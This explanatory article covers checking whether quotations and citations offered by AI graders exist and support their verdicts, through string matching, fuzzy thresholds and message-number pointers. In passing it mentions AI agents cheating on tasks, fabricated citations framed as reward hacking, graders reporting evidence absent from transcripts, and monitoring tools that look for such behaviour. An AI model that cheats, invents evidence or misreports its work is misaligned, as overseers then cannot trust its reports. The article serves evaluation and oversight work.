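# Checking that evidence quoted by AI graders exists and supports the verdict

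## What AI graders quote and how a quotation can fail

An AI grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model that judges a text against stated criteria. The text may be a student's essay, a chatbot's reply to a medical question, or a transcript of a coding assistant's work. Developers use AI graders because people cannot read everything language models write. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026).

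A set of such criteria is called a rubric. Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall mark, an analytic rubric yields separate marks for qualities such as clarity and accuracy, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Quotations fit atomic rubrics best, because one passage can often support a decision on one narrow requirement but usually can't support a mark of seven out of ten for a whole essay.

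### One criterion, one verdict

Take a short reply from a health chatbot:

> Chest pain can have many causes. If the pain lasts longer than fifteen minutes, call an ambulance. Do not drive yourself to hospital.

One rubric criterion is "Tells the user to call an ambulance if chest pain lasts longer than five minutes." The correct verdict is "not met" because the reply recommends an ambulance but would have a reader keep waiting after ten minutes of pain.

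*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a typical way to automate this decision. Its open-source software sends the grader the text and one criterion, with an instruction to ignore the text's overall quality. The grader returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", plus an explanation of one or two sentences. The software makes a separate call for each criterion, which reduces the risk that a good impression on one point will influence the verdict on another.

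A program then turns the verdicts into a score. In the simplest case, it adds up the points for the criteria that the reply meets and divides by the total points available. Suppose the ambulance criterion carries 10 points and a second criterion, "Warns the user against driving", carries 5. The reply meets only the second, so it scores 5/15, or 0.33. If the grader wrongly marks the ambulance criterion as met, the score rises to 1.0, and no one would suspect a mistake from the score alone.

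Designers ask for quotations so that someone can catch such mistakes. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, call the underlying problem "unverifiable score attribution": the grader gives a score and perhaps a plausible rationale, but no evidence that anyone can check against the text. A complete record for the chest-pain reply adds that evidence:

| Field | Content |
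|---|---|
| Criterion | Tells the user to call an ambulance if chest pain lasts longer than five minutes. |
| Verdict | Not met |
| Quotation | "If the pain lasts longer than fifteen minutes, call an ambulance." |
| Explanation | The reply recommends an ambulance only after fifteen minutes; the criterion requires five. |

A reviewer can complete the check by finding the quoted sentence and comparing two numbers. A program can find the sentence without help if the record stores the quotation in its own field.

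Many graders produce looser evidence. The default prompt in *Autorubric* calls for the grader to cite specific text within its explanation, so a program must first work out which words are the quotation. The prompt in *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by AI legal assistants, likewise calls for the original content and a statement of the error in a single sentence. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a paper on scoring student answers, has a separate evidence field of up to about 200 characters, but the field is optional and may hold either a verbatim quotation or a brief paraphrase. A search for identical words will fail on a paraphrase even when the paraphrase is fair, so a failed search there is only weak evidence that the grader made anything up. Other graders supply only an explanation and a verdict, as in the default prompt of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream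 Utility* (2026).

### How often the verdicts are wrong

The best AI graders are good, but they still make enough mistakes to justify checking their evidence. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases. Each case pairs a text written by a language model with one criterion and a human verdict. In 1,615 cases the text is a long research answer, and in 843 it is the transcript of a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself.

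The benchmark scores graders by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of truly met criteria that the grader marks as met and the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. This matters because the criterion is truly met in 698 of the 843 coding cases. A grader that always answered "met" would be right in 83% of those cases, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Peng and colleagues compute balanced accuracy for each of four categories of criteria and average the results.

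The study tested 18 models, the commercial ones in April and May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded research answers best, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 graded coding transcripts best, at 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.49% and 90.50% on the same cases, so the top graders look about as reliable as people.

That comparison needs some care because the annotators' own labels helped determine the answer key. Two groups of annotators labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the cases, and their disagreements were settled by a second look at the evidence. A mistake that both groups made would therefore count against neither. The coding average also combines two quite different scores. The hired annotators, whom the researchers had selected and trained, scored 94.76%, while the internal group scored 86.24%. The best AI grader scored more than five points below the hired annotators.

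Errors of this size add up because a rubric has many criteria. The research questions on which Rao and Callison-Burch tested their software have about 14 criteria each. If a grader judges nine in ten criteria correctly and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake on about three in four of these rubrics. Everyday rubrics may well be harder to grade than the benchmark, since Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous or unverifiable criteria from it.

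A second AI grader could do the auditing instead, but comparing the two graders' verdicts isn't enough to establish which are correct. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two graders on 2,793 verdicts and found that they agreed on 78.5%. The other 600 or so clearly deserve a second look, but the disagreement doesn't show which grader is right. Graders can also agree with each other and still differ from humans. In all seven graded-scale comparisons in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one dataset, human labels put 36.3% of the items at levels 4 and 5, while none of five AI graders put more than 4.2% there. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five graders disagreed most. The graders then agreed with each other more, but came no closer to human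 annotators.

Results are better for yes-or-no criteria on long texts, where Peng and colleagues found that three leading models mostly made different mistakes. The average overlap was 16.1% on research answers and 20.6% on coding transcripts, so a second grader would flag many errors. Asking the same grader again helps less, because repetition averages out random slips but not consistent mistakes. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, was wrong in most of nine attempts on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and a majority vote confirms such errors. Someone still has to check the text, and can start with the passage the grader quoted.

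### Five ways a quotation can fail

A quotation can itself be wrong, however, and in several distinct ways. Suppose that a grader returns "met" for the ambulance criterion, and consider what it might offer as evidence:

| Failure | Quotation offered for "met" | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | "Ring the emergency number as soon as your chest hurts." | The reply contains no such sentence. |
| Altered | "If the pain lasts longer than five minutes, call an ambulance." | The reply has "fifteen", not "five". |
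| Irrelevant | "Do not drive yourself to hospital." | The words are real but concern driving. |
| Insufficient | "call an ambulance" | The words are real and relevant but omit the time limit. |
| Outweighed | "If chest pain lasts longer than five minutes, call an ambulance." | A longer reply contains this sentence, but also the fifteen-minute one. |

Invented and altered quotations differ in degree, but the difference matters to a reviewer. An altered quotation comes from a real passage, so the reviewer can restore the original words and check whether they still support the verdict. Often they do, because the grader has only changed a capital letter or dropped a comma. In this example they don't, because one word out of eleven is different and the verdict depends on that word. A program that accepts near matches could easily accept this quotation, so the matching method matters.

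Searching the text for a quotation cannot show that it is irrelevant, because the words are there. Peng and colleagues give a condensed example based on a real case. A coding assistant refuses to reveal a secret key, but in refusing it discloses a hidden instruction from its developer. The criterion is whether the assistant kept its hidden instructions to itself, and the grader marks it as met because the assistant refused to reveal secrets. The refusal was real and correct, but it is evidence about a different requirement.

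Insufficient quotations are harder to spot because they look like the right passage. "Call an ambulance" is exactly the advice the criterion is about, so a hurried reviewer might accept it without noticing that the missing condition lies just outside the quotation marks. RuVerBench asked graders for short justifications and did not test quotations, but it found the same pattern in their reasoning. Peng and colleagues identified two main kinds of error, one of which was treating fragmentary evidence as if it fully satisfied a criterion. In one case, a table row had to include a study's title, a particular statistical test and a point about industry diversification. The grader passed the row because it gave the market, the period and the main conclusion.

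A grader might also accurately quote the whole fifteen-minute sentence and still return "met", even though the sentence contradicts that verdict. This quotation can be classed as insufficient because it fails to establish the verdict, though some checking schemes give contradiction its own category. A reader or a second model is needed to judge entailment, which is whether a passage makes a statement true.

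An example of the last failure needs a longer reply, because nothing in the original would justify "met". Suppose the chatbot had opened with "If chest pain lasts longer than five minutes, call an ambulance" and then continued as before, including the fifteen-minute sentence. The opening sentence satisfies the criterion on its own, but the two sentences together give the user contradictory advice. A grader could now support either verdict with a genuine, relevant and seemingly decisive quotation. The rubric's author may have to decide whether such a reply should pass, but a reviewer who sees only the opening sentence will not know about the contradiction.

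GPT-5.4 made this mistake in a RuVerBench case where the criterion required a coding agent to combine similar software tests into a single test that runs with different inputs. It found some tests of that kind, missed the repetitive ones elsewhere, and passed the work. The human annotators had instructions not to decide from a single passage when relevant evidence might appear elsewhere. But the coding transcripts average 49,400 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), so a reviewer who reads a whole transcript to rule out contrary evidence loses much of the time the quotation was supposed to save.

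### Which text the words come from

Some graders quote not only the graded text but also a source document, such as a medical guideline or a contract, to show that a claim in the graded text is correct. *VERDI* (2026) describes one such grader, which checks whether a source document supports each factual claim in a model's output. A full record of this check needs both the claim, copied from the output, and the evidence, copied from the source.

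A checker must compare each quotation with the text it is attributed to. If a grader quotes a guideline as recommending an ambulance after five minutes, searching the chatbot's reply for those words cannot show whether the quotation is genuine. The guideline might contain them even if the reply does not. The quotation would then be genuine, but it would not show that the chatbot gave the advice.

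The criterion itself can cause the same confusion. The words "chest pain lasts longer than five minutes" are not in the original reply, but they are in the criterion, which the grader received along with it. A program that searched the grader's whole prompt instead of just the reply would find the phrase and report a match.

Sometimes the passage a grader quotes from an essay is itself a quotation from the assigned reading. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the grader supports a verdict on the student's use of sources with the words "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs," which the student had put in quotation marks. Finding that sentence in the essay proves that the student wrote it, but checking whether the student copied it correctly requires the reading.

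Much of the research on quotations is about systems that quote sources but don't grade. For example, in *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer clinical questions and support each claim with words from a guideline. They checked first whether the quoted words were in the guideline, and then whether those words were enough to support the claim. The same two checks apply to an AI grader, but the failure rates may differ, because a model that quotes a guideline to support its own answer has a different task from one that quotes someone else's essay to justify a verdict.

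### Whether the quotation influenced the verdict

Even a flawless quotation does not show how the grader reached its verdict. The passage may have led to the verdict, or the grader may have reached it for other reasons and then found a passage to fit. Researchers call this the question of faithfulness. Rao and Callison-Burch call language models' explanations "post-hoc rationalizations" and do not consider them a substitute for human review.

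The order of the verdict and the explanation in a grader's record suggests, but does not prove, whether the grader chose a quotation before or after deciding. Language models write from left to right, and the format in *Autorubric* puts the verdict first, so any quotation in the explanation is written after the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses the opposite order. However, a model that writes the verdict first may have already picked out the passage in reasoning that the record omits, and a model that writes the explanation first may already lean towards a verdict.

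A quotation can support a verdict without being the grader's reason for it, and this can lead to errors on other texts. Suppose a grader marks the chest-pain reply "not met" and quotes the fifteen-minute sentence, but actually rejected the reply because it was short. The verdict is correct and the quotation supports it, so a reviewer would have no reason to object. But the same grader might reject an equally short reply that says five minutes.

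## Whether the quoted words are in the text

A program can catch invented and altered quotations without understanding them, because it only has to compare strings of characters. The comparison also takes little computing. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), using a language model to extract facts from 2,000 scientific papers cost about $400, while matching the supporting passages against the papers took minutes on an ordinary processor.

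It is hard to decide how closely a quotation must match the text. Requiring identical characters means rejecting genuine quotations over a missing asterisk. Allowing small differences avoids this, but can mean accepting "five" in place of "fifteen". A checker can limit both kinds of error by starting with the strictest test and relaxing it one step at a time.

### The matching procedure

The search stops at the first step that produces a match:

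1. Select the text to which the grader attributes the quotation.
2. Search it for the quotation, character for character.
3. If that fails, remove differences of case, spacing and formatting from both the quotation and the text, and search again.
4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and look for the fragments in order.
5. If nothing matches, find the most similar passage and score the similarity. This step is optional.

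The checker needs to search the same version of the document that the grader received. If the grader receives an answer with its formatting symbols but the checker searches a cleaned copy, genuine quotations can fail the check. The simplest safeguard is to store the exact characters sent to the grader and search those.

Exact matching accepts few invented quotations, because a model that makes up a whole sentence will almost never produce one that is in the text. But it raises false alarms by rejecting some genuine quotations. For example, it rejects "Call an ambulance." because the chest-pain reply has "call an ambulance." with a small "c".

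Exact matching can also accept a quotation that starts or ends partway through a word or number. If the reply had given the time limit as "15 minutes", the quotation "5 minutes, call an ambulance" would still match. A program can prevent this by requiring every match to begin and end at a word boundary.

Normalized matching removes most of the false alarms. *Spec 053* (2026), the design document for a program that rates symptoms of depression from interview transcripts, lists the steps. The program converts the quotation and the transcript to a standard set of characters, straightens curly quotation marks, and deletes invisible characters and tags for sounds such as laughter. It also reduces each run of spaces to one space and changes everything to lower case. It then accepts the quotation if the normalized transcript contains it.

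However, the program can no longer detect any difference that normalization has removed. The character conversion in this recipe turns 10² into 102. The rule for tags deletes everything between angle brackets, which does little harm in an interview but could be dangerous in a medical text. For example, "Pressure <90 or >140" and "pressure <120 or >140" both become "pressure 140", so a quotation with the wrong lower limit would pass.

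*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter for an AI grader that decides whether chatbots' answers conflict with clauses of Russian professional codes of ethics. When the grader finds that an answer violates a prohibition, it quotes the offending words. Of 1,343 such quotations, 837 (62.3%) matched the answer character for character. Another 288 matched once the researchers ignored markdown, the symbols that mark bold type or headings, which the grader had left out when copying. This raised the match rate to 83.8%. A further 133 quotations were shortened or reordered, and only 85 (6.3%) did not occur in the answers at all.

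The matching rule can determine whether a grader passes. Anichkov and colleagues committed in advance to exact matching and a target of 95%. In the data they released, 62.7% of the grader's 1,120 quotations matched exactly, and 95.1% matched under the most lenient rule. A match rate therefore means little unless the rule is published with it.

Quotations with ellipses need a separate step because they do not appear in the source as one continuous string. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on detecting invented legal citations, tells its checker that an ellipsis permits only the omission of intervening text. If any visible part of the quotation is missing from the court's opinion, the checker must reject the whole sentence. The checker does not search for bracketed words, since brackets mark changes made by the person quoting.

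A program can apply the same rule by finding one fragment and then searching for the next from where it ends. This catches rearranged fragments but not the omission of an important word. A grader could shorten "Do not drive yourself to hospital" to "Do ... drive yourself to hospital" and pass, because both fragments are in the text and in the right order. A quote that leaves out the number, such as "If the pain lasts longer than ... minutes, call an ambulance," would pass for the same reason.

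A checker could limit the length of the gap, but here a gap of one word is enough to mislead. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by banning ellipses. Each quotation must be one unbroken passage, and a model that needs two passages must submit two quotations.

### Scoring near matches

Fuzzy matching replaces the yes-or-no search with a similarity score and a threshold. One common measure is token overlap, where the tokens are usually words:

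> overlap = words of the quotation that also occur in the passage ÷ words in the quotation

The program counts a repeated word at most as many times as it appears in the passage. It ignores word order, so "the doctor should call the patient" and "the patient should call the doctor" overlap 100%.

Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the quotation and the first j characters of the passage. If either string is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. The program fills in the remaining values with this rule:

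> d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i − 1, j) + 1, d(i, j − 1) + 1 and d(i − 1, j − 1) + c

Here c is 0 if the i-th character of the quotation is the same as the j-th character of the passage, and 1 if it is different. The final value, D, is the edit distance between the complete strings. Dividing by length turns it into a similarity:

> similarity = 1 − D ÷ length of the longer string

With either measure, the program must compare the quotation with passages of about the same length and keep the best score. Even an exact quotation would score close to zero if the program used edit distance to compare it with an entire essay.

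The altered quotation in the running example is "If the pain lasts longer than five minutes, call an ambulance." Ten of its 11 words are in the genuine sentence, an overlap of 91%. Changing "fifteen" to "five" takes one character substitution and three deletions, and the genuine sentence has 65 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/65, or 94%. The quotation passes a threshold of 80% or 90% on both measures, even though the change reverses the verdict.

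The table compares it with three other quotations that a grader might take from the same reply. The program normalizes the text before calculating the scores.

| Quotation | Exact match | Normalized match | Token overlap | Edit similarity | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call an ambulance." | No | Yes | 100% | 100% | None |
| "call for an ambulance" | No | No | 75% | 81% | None |
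| "If the pain lasts longer than five minutes, call an ambulance." | No | No | 91% | 94% | Reverses the verdict |
| "drive yourself to hospital" | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | Reverses the advice |

No threshold sorts these quotations correctly. A 90% threshold rejects the harmless "for" and accepts the harmful "five". Raising it to 95% would reject both, and lowering it enough to accept "for" would still accept "five".

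A percentage threshold allows more wrong words in a longer quotation. At 90% token overlap, a four-word quotation can't contain any wrong words, but a 40-word quotation can contain four. A changed dose or date is therefore easiest to miss in a long quotation.

*Spec 053* leaves fuzzy matching off by default for a related reason: it can accept paraphrases. It recommends a threshold of 0.9 to allow for minor differences in spacing and punctuation, warns that 0.8 may admit some paraphrasing, and considers anything lower too permissive. If a user turns fuzzy matching on, the threshold starts at 0.85. These figures are design judgments, with no measurements given to support them. The document argues more persuasively for strict matching on the grounds that the grader's instructions require verbatim excerpts, so a paraphrase fails to follow them even if it is fair.

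Fuzzy matching is still useful for finding the passage that the grader probably meant. A program can show the quotation beside the nearest passage, highlight the differences, and let a reviewer decide whether to accept the quotation. A reviewer can judge a difference such as "five" versus "fifteen" in seconds.

### Rules for small but decisive changes

A system that must accept near matches automatically can at least treat some words more strictly than others. After finding the nearest passage, the program lists the numbers in the passage and in the quotation, and rejects the quotation if the lists differ. It does the same for negations and exceptions, such as "not", "never" and "unless". The number check would catch "five" in place of "fifteen" if the program recognizes numbers written as words. The program should also treat "15" and "fifteen" as equal to avoid new false alarms.

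Names sometimes need equally strict matching. Acharya and colleagues accept approximate matches for supporting passages but not for climate model names, because names as similar as ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5 can refer to different models.

No list of special words will be complete. Changing "longer than fifteen minutes" to "less than fifteen minutes" reverses the advice without altering a number or a negation. So does changing "before" to "after" in an instruction about when to take a medicine. If a wrong verdict would have serious consequences, it is safer to accept only exact and normalized matches and send everything else to a reviewer.

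None of these rules catches "drive yourself to hospital", because the grader copied the words exactly. The quotation is misleading because of what the grader left out. A minimum length helps a little, because it excludes quotations such as "no" or "the" that would match almost any text. But the misleading quotation has four words and 26 characters, and a minimum high enough to exclude it would also exclude many good short quotations.

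Showing the reviewer whole sentences works better. The program can find the quoted words, extend the match to the nearest sentence boundaries and display "Do not drive yourself to hospital." This restores the missing "not" without requiring anything more from the grader. It also repairs quotations that leave out a condition, as "call an ambulance" does. The method works less well in tables, computer code and hurried chat messages, where sentence boundaries may be missing. It also fails when the correction is in a neighbouring sentence, as when a chatbot repeats common advice and then says in the next sentence that it is a myth.

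When the text is a transcript, the check also needs to establish who spoke the quoted words. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour says to call an ambulance if chest pain lasts longer than five minutes," and the chatbot replies with its fifteen-minute advice. A grader could quote the user's sentence as evidence that the chatbot met the criterion, and a search of the whole transcript would find the quotation. *Spec 053* passes the whole transcript to its matching function, so an interviewer's question about hopelessness could pass as a patient's statement if the transcript includes both speakers.

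The remedy is to store the speaker with each message and search only the messages of the person or system being assessed. Speech reported within a message is harder, because the program would need to work out whose opinion the words express. Pavlíček and colleagues give that task to a language model. When a claim is about what somebody said, they instruct the model to check the speaker, the statement and the time separately, and not to count similar words from another person.

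A quotation can include the full sentence and be attributed to the right speaker but still not support the verdict. *GRACE* (2026), a project that tests legal reasoning about Canadian statutes, uses string matching only to confirm that quotations are real, and has a language model judge the reasoning in a sample of the answers.

### Why genuine quotations fail to match

A failed match doesn't prove that the quoted words are missing from the text, because the search may be at fault. The clearest examples come from systems that extract data rather than grade. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes a model that read encyclopedia entries on about 410,000 plant and animal species. It recorded traits such as adult size and toxicity, and usually quoted a short Chinese phrase to support each value. Wang then searched the entries for all 5,427,588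 quotations and found 90.12% of them verbatim.

That leaves 536,231 failures, many of which have an innocent explanation. Some of the evidence came from a separate database field that the search did not cover. The main example is a species' status under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife. Only 20.20% of the quotations for this trait matched, and the trait accounts for 37% of all failures. Without these quotations, the match rate rises to 93.49%.

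Quotation marks caused other failures. Before searching, the program converted each entry to a format that puts a backslash before every quotation mark. If an entry called a plant the "king of ferns", the program would search text that read `\"king of ferns\"`. The model's quotation would have no backslashes, so the search would fail even though the model had copied the phrase correctly.

Wang does not count how many failures each cause explains, but the published figures limit how many the separate field can explain. About 246,000 quotations came from that field, so even if all of them failed, some 290,000 failures, or 5% of all the quotations, would need another explanation. Escaped quotation marks may account for many of these.

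Another reason to doubt that the remaining failures are mostly invented quotations is that the pipeline stored only quotations that had passed an exact-match filter. The filter removed 1,025,226 candidates, about 15% of the cases in which the model offered a value. If Wang's later search had covered the same text in the same form, it should have found every stored quotation. The failures therefore probably result more from differences between the two searches than from errors in the model's copying. The 90.12% figure also does not measure how accurately the model quotes, because the filter had already removed the quotations it could not find.

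Acharya and colleagues had a different problem with their climate papers. The model that extracted the facts read each PDF directly, while the checker searched a text version produced by another program. The two often rendered tables and figures differently. The researchers measured the failure rate at three similarity thresholds, with and without the evidence that the model had drawn from tables and figures:

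| Similarity threshold | All evidence | Without tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Lowering the threshold by ten points removed only about a fifth of the failures, whereas leaving out tables and figures removed about four-fifths. A developer who lowered the threshold in response to the 7.7% would have accepted more altered quotations without fixing the main cause.

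The study labels all of these failures hallucinations, which is too strong because the checker may have been unable to find evidence that was there. But the lower figures don't show that the model was accurate either, since the excluded passages were not verified and a model can misread a table. One rejected passage was about the number of vertical levels in a weather model. The claim was plausible and the wording resembled the paper, but nothing in the extracted text was similar enough to confirm it, so someone would have to check the PDF.

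Checking whether a passage supports a fact cannot replace matching the passage against the paper, because the support check assumes the passage is genuine. In the full run, the matching step removed 1,014 extracted facts, and an AI judge rated 835 of them as correct. But the judge read the passage supplied by the extracting model, not the paper, so a well-written invention would have passed too.

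Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, tested quotations from aircraft accident reports by exact match alone and used a more careful label, "non-verbatim", for the failures. They state that a failed match does not by itself show that the content is unfaithful. They also leave the match rate undefined when a model supplies no quotations, so that the model gets neither a perfect score nor a zero.

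An AI grader's verdict can be right even when the checking program can't find its quotation in the text. The program should flag the record without changing the verdict, and keep the failed quotation so that a developer can look for patterns. If most failures involve tables or quotation marks, the developer should fix the search before concluding that the grader misquoted. Alternatively, the grader can give a sentence number and the program can copy the sentence.

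### Checking works outside the text

All of these tests require the whole text. If a search of the chatbot's reply doesn't find a quoted sentence, and the developer has ruled out formatting problems, the sentence is not in the reply. When a criterion asks whether an essay cites real sources, a checker needs an equally complete collection of the world's publications, and none exists.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 language models and collected 40,840 citations from their answers. A program looked for the cited works in online databases. It confirmed 21.7% of the citations as real, classed 42.9% as fabricated and could not verify the other 35.4%.

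On a hand-checked sample, the program agreed with human labels only 46% of the time, partly because it could not judge whether a real work supported the claim attached to it. It also could not distinguish works that do not exist from works missing from its databases. For example, academic databases do not cover American case law, so Naboulsi used CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and treated rulings missing from it as unverifiable. Otherwise, genuine but obscure rulings would have counted as fabrications.

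Partly correct references also need a rule, as altered quotations do. Naboulsi treats a real work cited with the wrong year as genuine but careless. A reference that pairs a real title with another work's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists.

A language model with web access then re-examined the 31,980 citations that the program had not confirmed. This helped, but the model's searches became less reliable during the study, and it failed to confirm some real works. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits.

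A checker of outside references needs a separate result for "could not check", which it should never count as "fabricated". The same applies when the developer has stored only part of the graded text. If the log keeps only the second half of a long transcript, a quotation that the search doesn't find may be invented or may come from the missing half.

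## Citing by number instead of quoting

A grader that never copies words cannot miscopy them. Software can number the sentences or messages of the graded text, ask the grader for a number, and then display the passage with that number. For the chest-pain reply, the grader would receive this:

> [1] Chest pain can have many causes. [2] If the pain lasts longer than fifteen minutes, call an ambulance. [3] Do not drive yourself to hospital.

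If the grader answers "not met" and cites sentence 2, the reviewer sees that sentence exactly as the chatbot wrote it. The grader may still misread "fifteen" as "five", but the mistake can't get into the evidence. The grader also can't cut the "not" out of sentence 3, because the software always displays the whole sentence. And the grader can't present the criterion's own words as evidence, because only the sentences in the chatbot's reply are numbered.

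### How Inspect Scout resolves a message number

By default, Inspect Scout, an open-source library for analysing transcripts, cites messages by number. The UK AI Security Institute built it with the software developer Meridian Labs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on its features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* gives an example in which a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. The grader has to decide whether the assistant refused:

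1. Scout removes any system messages, which contain the developer's instructions to the assistant, and labels the remaining messages [M1], [M2] and so on.
2. It sends the labelled transcript to the grader with the question, and asks for an explanation that includes the labels of the relevant messages.
3. The grader explains that the assistant clearly refused in [M2], and gives its answer, "yes", on the last line.
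4. A function finds "[M2]" in the explanation and looks up which message had that label.
5. Scout stores the answer, the explanation and the original message's own identifier.

The identifier matters because a label such as [M2] is temporary. If the developer later includes system messages, the numbering will shift, and an old number could lead to a different message without any warning. An old quotation would still match the same words.

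Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that when a transcript is too long for the grader to read at once, Scout splits it into segments, which the grader judges separately. The numbering continues across segments, so if the first ends at [M40], the second starts at [M41]. All segments share one lookup table, so if the grader cites [M3] while judging the second segment, the label could resolve to a message that the grader did not receive with that segment. A developer can catch this by accepting only labels from the segment being judged.

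Requiring graders to point to their evidence may also make their verdicts more accurate. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn that graders sometimes report content that is clearly not in a transcript. They recommend making graders cite the relevant section, for example by line number, to reduce false reports and help human reviewers. This advice draws on experience at several organisations that evaluate AI, including the UK institute and CAISI, but Dubois and colleagues do not measure its effect. They present their recommendations as considerations, not universal rules, and call for systematic research.

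### Message numbers in safety testing

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which reviewer models cite messages by number. CAISI built it to look for cheating by AI agents because it had too many transcripts for people to read them all. Three different reviewer models receive the transcript, a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, and information about the intended solution. For each kind of cheating a reviewer finds, it returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports cases with an average of at least 5.

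Averaging the scores can hide disagreement between reviewers. Scores of 9, 4 and 2 average 5, so a case can reach the threshold even though two of the three reviewers have doubts. All three reviewers could also give a 6 but cite unrelated messages. CAISI describes combining the scores but not comparing the message numbers, which would be a simple check. If all three reviewers cite message 31, a person knows where to start reading. If they cite different messages, they may not have found the same incident.

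Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave, also uses a judge that cites messages. One model, the auditor, talks to the model under test, and the judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of 38 built-in dimensions, such as flattering the user or recognising that the conversation is a test.

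According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge writes a summary, a list of highlights and a justification for every score above 1, all citing messages by labels such as [M12]. On most dimensions, 1 is the best score, so if the judge overlooks an incident and gives a 1, a reviewer has no justification to check. The judge also reads attempts that the auditor abandoned by rewinding the conversation, so a label may point to a reply that isn't in the final conversation.

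According to HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier*, a secondary account, the judge in the original version extracted highlights and citations before scoring, then based its analysis on them. The article credits this approach with substantially reducing invented details. Meridian Labs' guide to the current version lists the judge's outputs but not their order, so it is unclear whether the current judge works the same way.

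In Petri's original documentation, *Scorer*, each highlight includes a description and the quoted text, which a program could search for in the transcript. The current guide describes highlights tagged with message labels instead.

### Pointing to part of a message

A message label is precise enough when the message is two sentences long. But one message in a coding transcript may contain an entire file, and a reviewer who follows the label still has to find the relevant line.

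Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, can cite a range of characters within a message. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a developer can turn on citations for any text field in the judge's output, such as the explanation, and the judge then supports that field with specific passages. In Transluce's *Transcript*, the label T0B3 means the fourth message of the first transcript, because both counts start at zero. Messages keep their original numbers even if the judge reads only the last five.

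Docent's published code for displaying users' comments checks that a character range starts inside the message, ends after it starts, and does not run past the end of the message. If a range fails, the software displays the comment without highlighting anything. This check catches impossible ranges but not ranges that select the wrong text. For example, a range from character 10 to character 40 passes in any message of at least 40 characters.

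Some companies build pointers into their models' APIs. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits a document into sentences, lets Claude cite one or more of them, and returns the cited text and its location. For plain text, the location is a range of characters, counted from 0, that excludes the end position. In the chest-pain reply, the fifteen-minute sentence and the space after it would have the range 33 to 99.

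Claude writes the citation in an internal format, and software converts this into a range and copies out the text, so Claude does not have to count those characters. Asking a grader to supply the range itself would be riskier, because language models process text as tokens and can miscount characters. If the range for the last sentence of the reply started seven characters late, the reviewer would see "drive yourself to hospital."

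Citations give page numbers for PDFs and block numbers for text that a developer has divided into custom blocks. Custom blocks suit transcripts and code best, because the developer can decide whether a block is a message, a paragraph or a single line. The feature can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text.

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed that every citation would contain a valid pointer. It also reported that the feature cited the most relevant passages significantly more often than prompting alone, but gave no figures. Even with this guarantee, a statement may have no citation. The current documentation tells developers to check for this, and warns that Claude may return few or no citations if the prompt demands only JSON, a structured data format that many graders use. It suggests asking for one line per field instead. Anthropic designed the feature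 for questions about documents, but a grader could use the same layout, with one line and at least one citation per criterion.

Tools start numbering from different values, which can easily cause mistakes. Scout numbers messages from 1 and Docent from 0, while Anthropic counts characters and blocks from 0 but PDF pages from 1. If the display software starts from the wrong number, every pointer will lead to a neighbouring passage. A correct citation of the fifteen-minute sentence would then display "Do not drive yourself to hospital", and the software would report no error. Developers can test for this by citing a few known passages before grading begins.

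### What a valid number shows

Pointers prevent altered evidence but make some other failures harder to detect:

| | Quotation | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words | Possible | Impossible if the software copies the passage correctly |
| Invented evidence | Usually fails to match | Fails only if the number does not exist |
| Wrong passage | Matches if the words are genuine | Resolves if the number exists |
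| Precision | The exact words | The numbered sentence, message or page |
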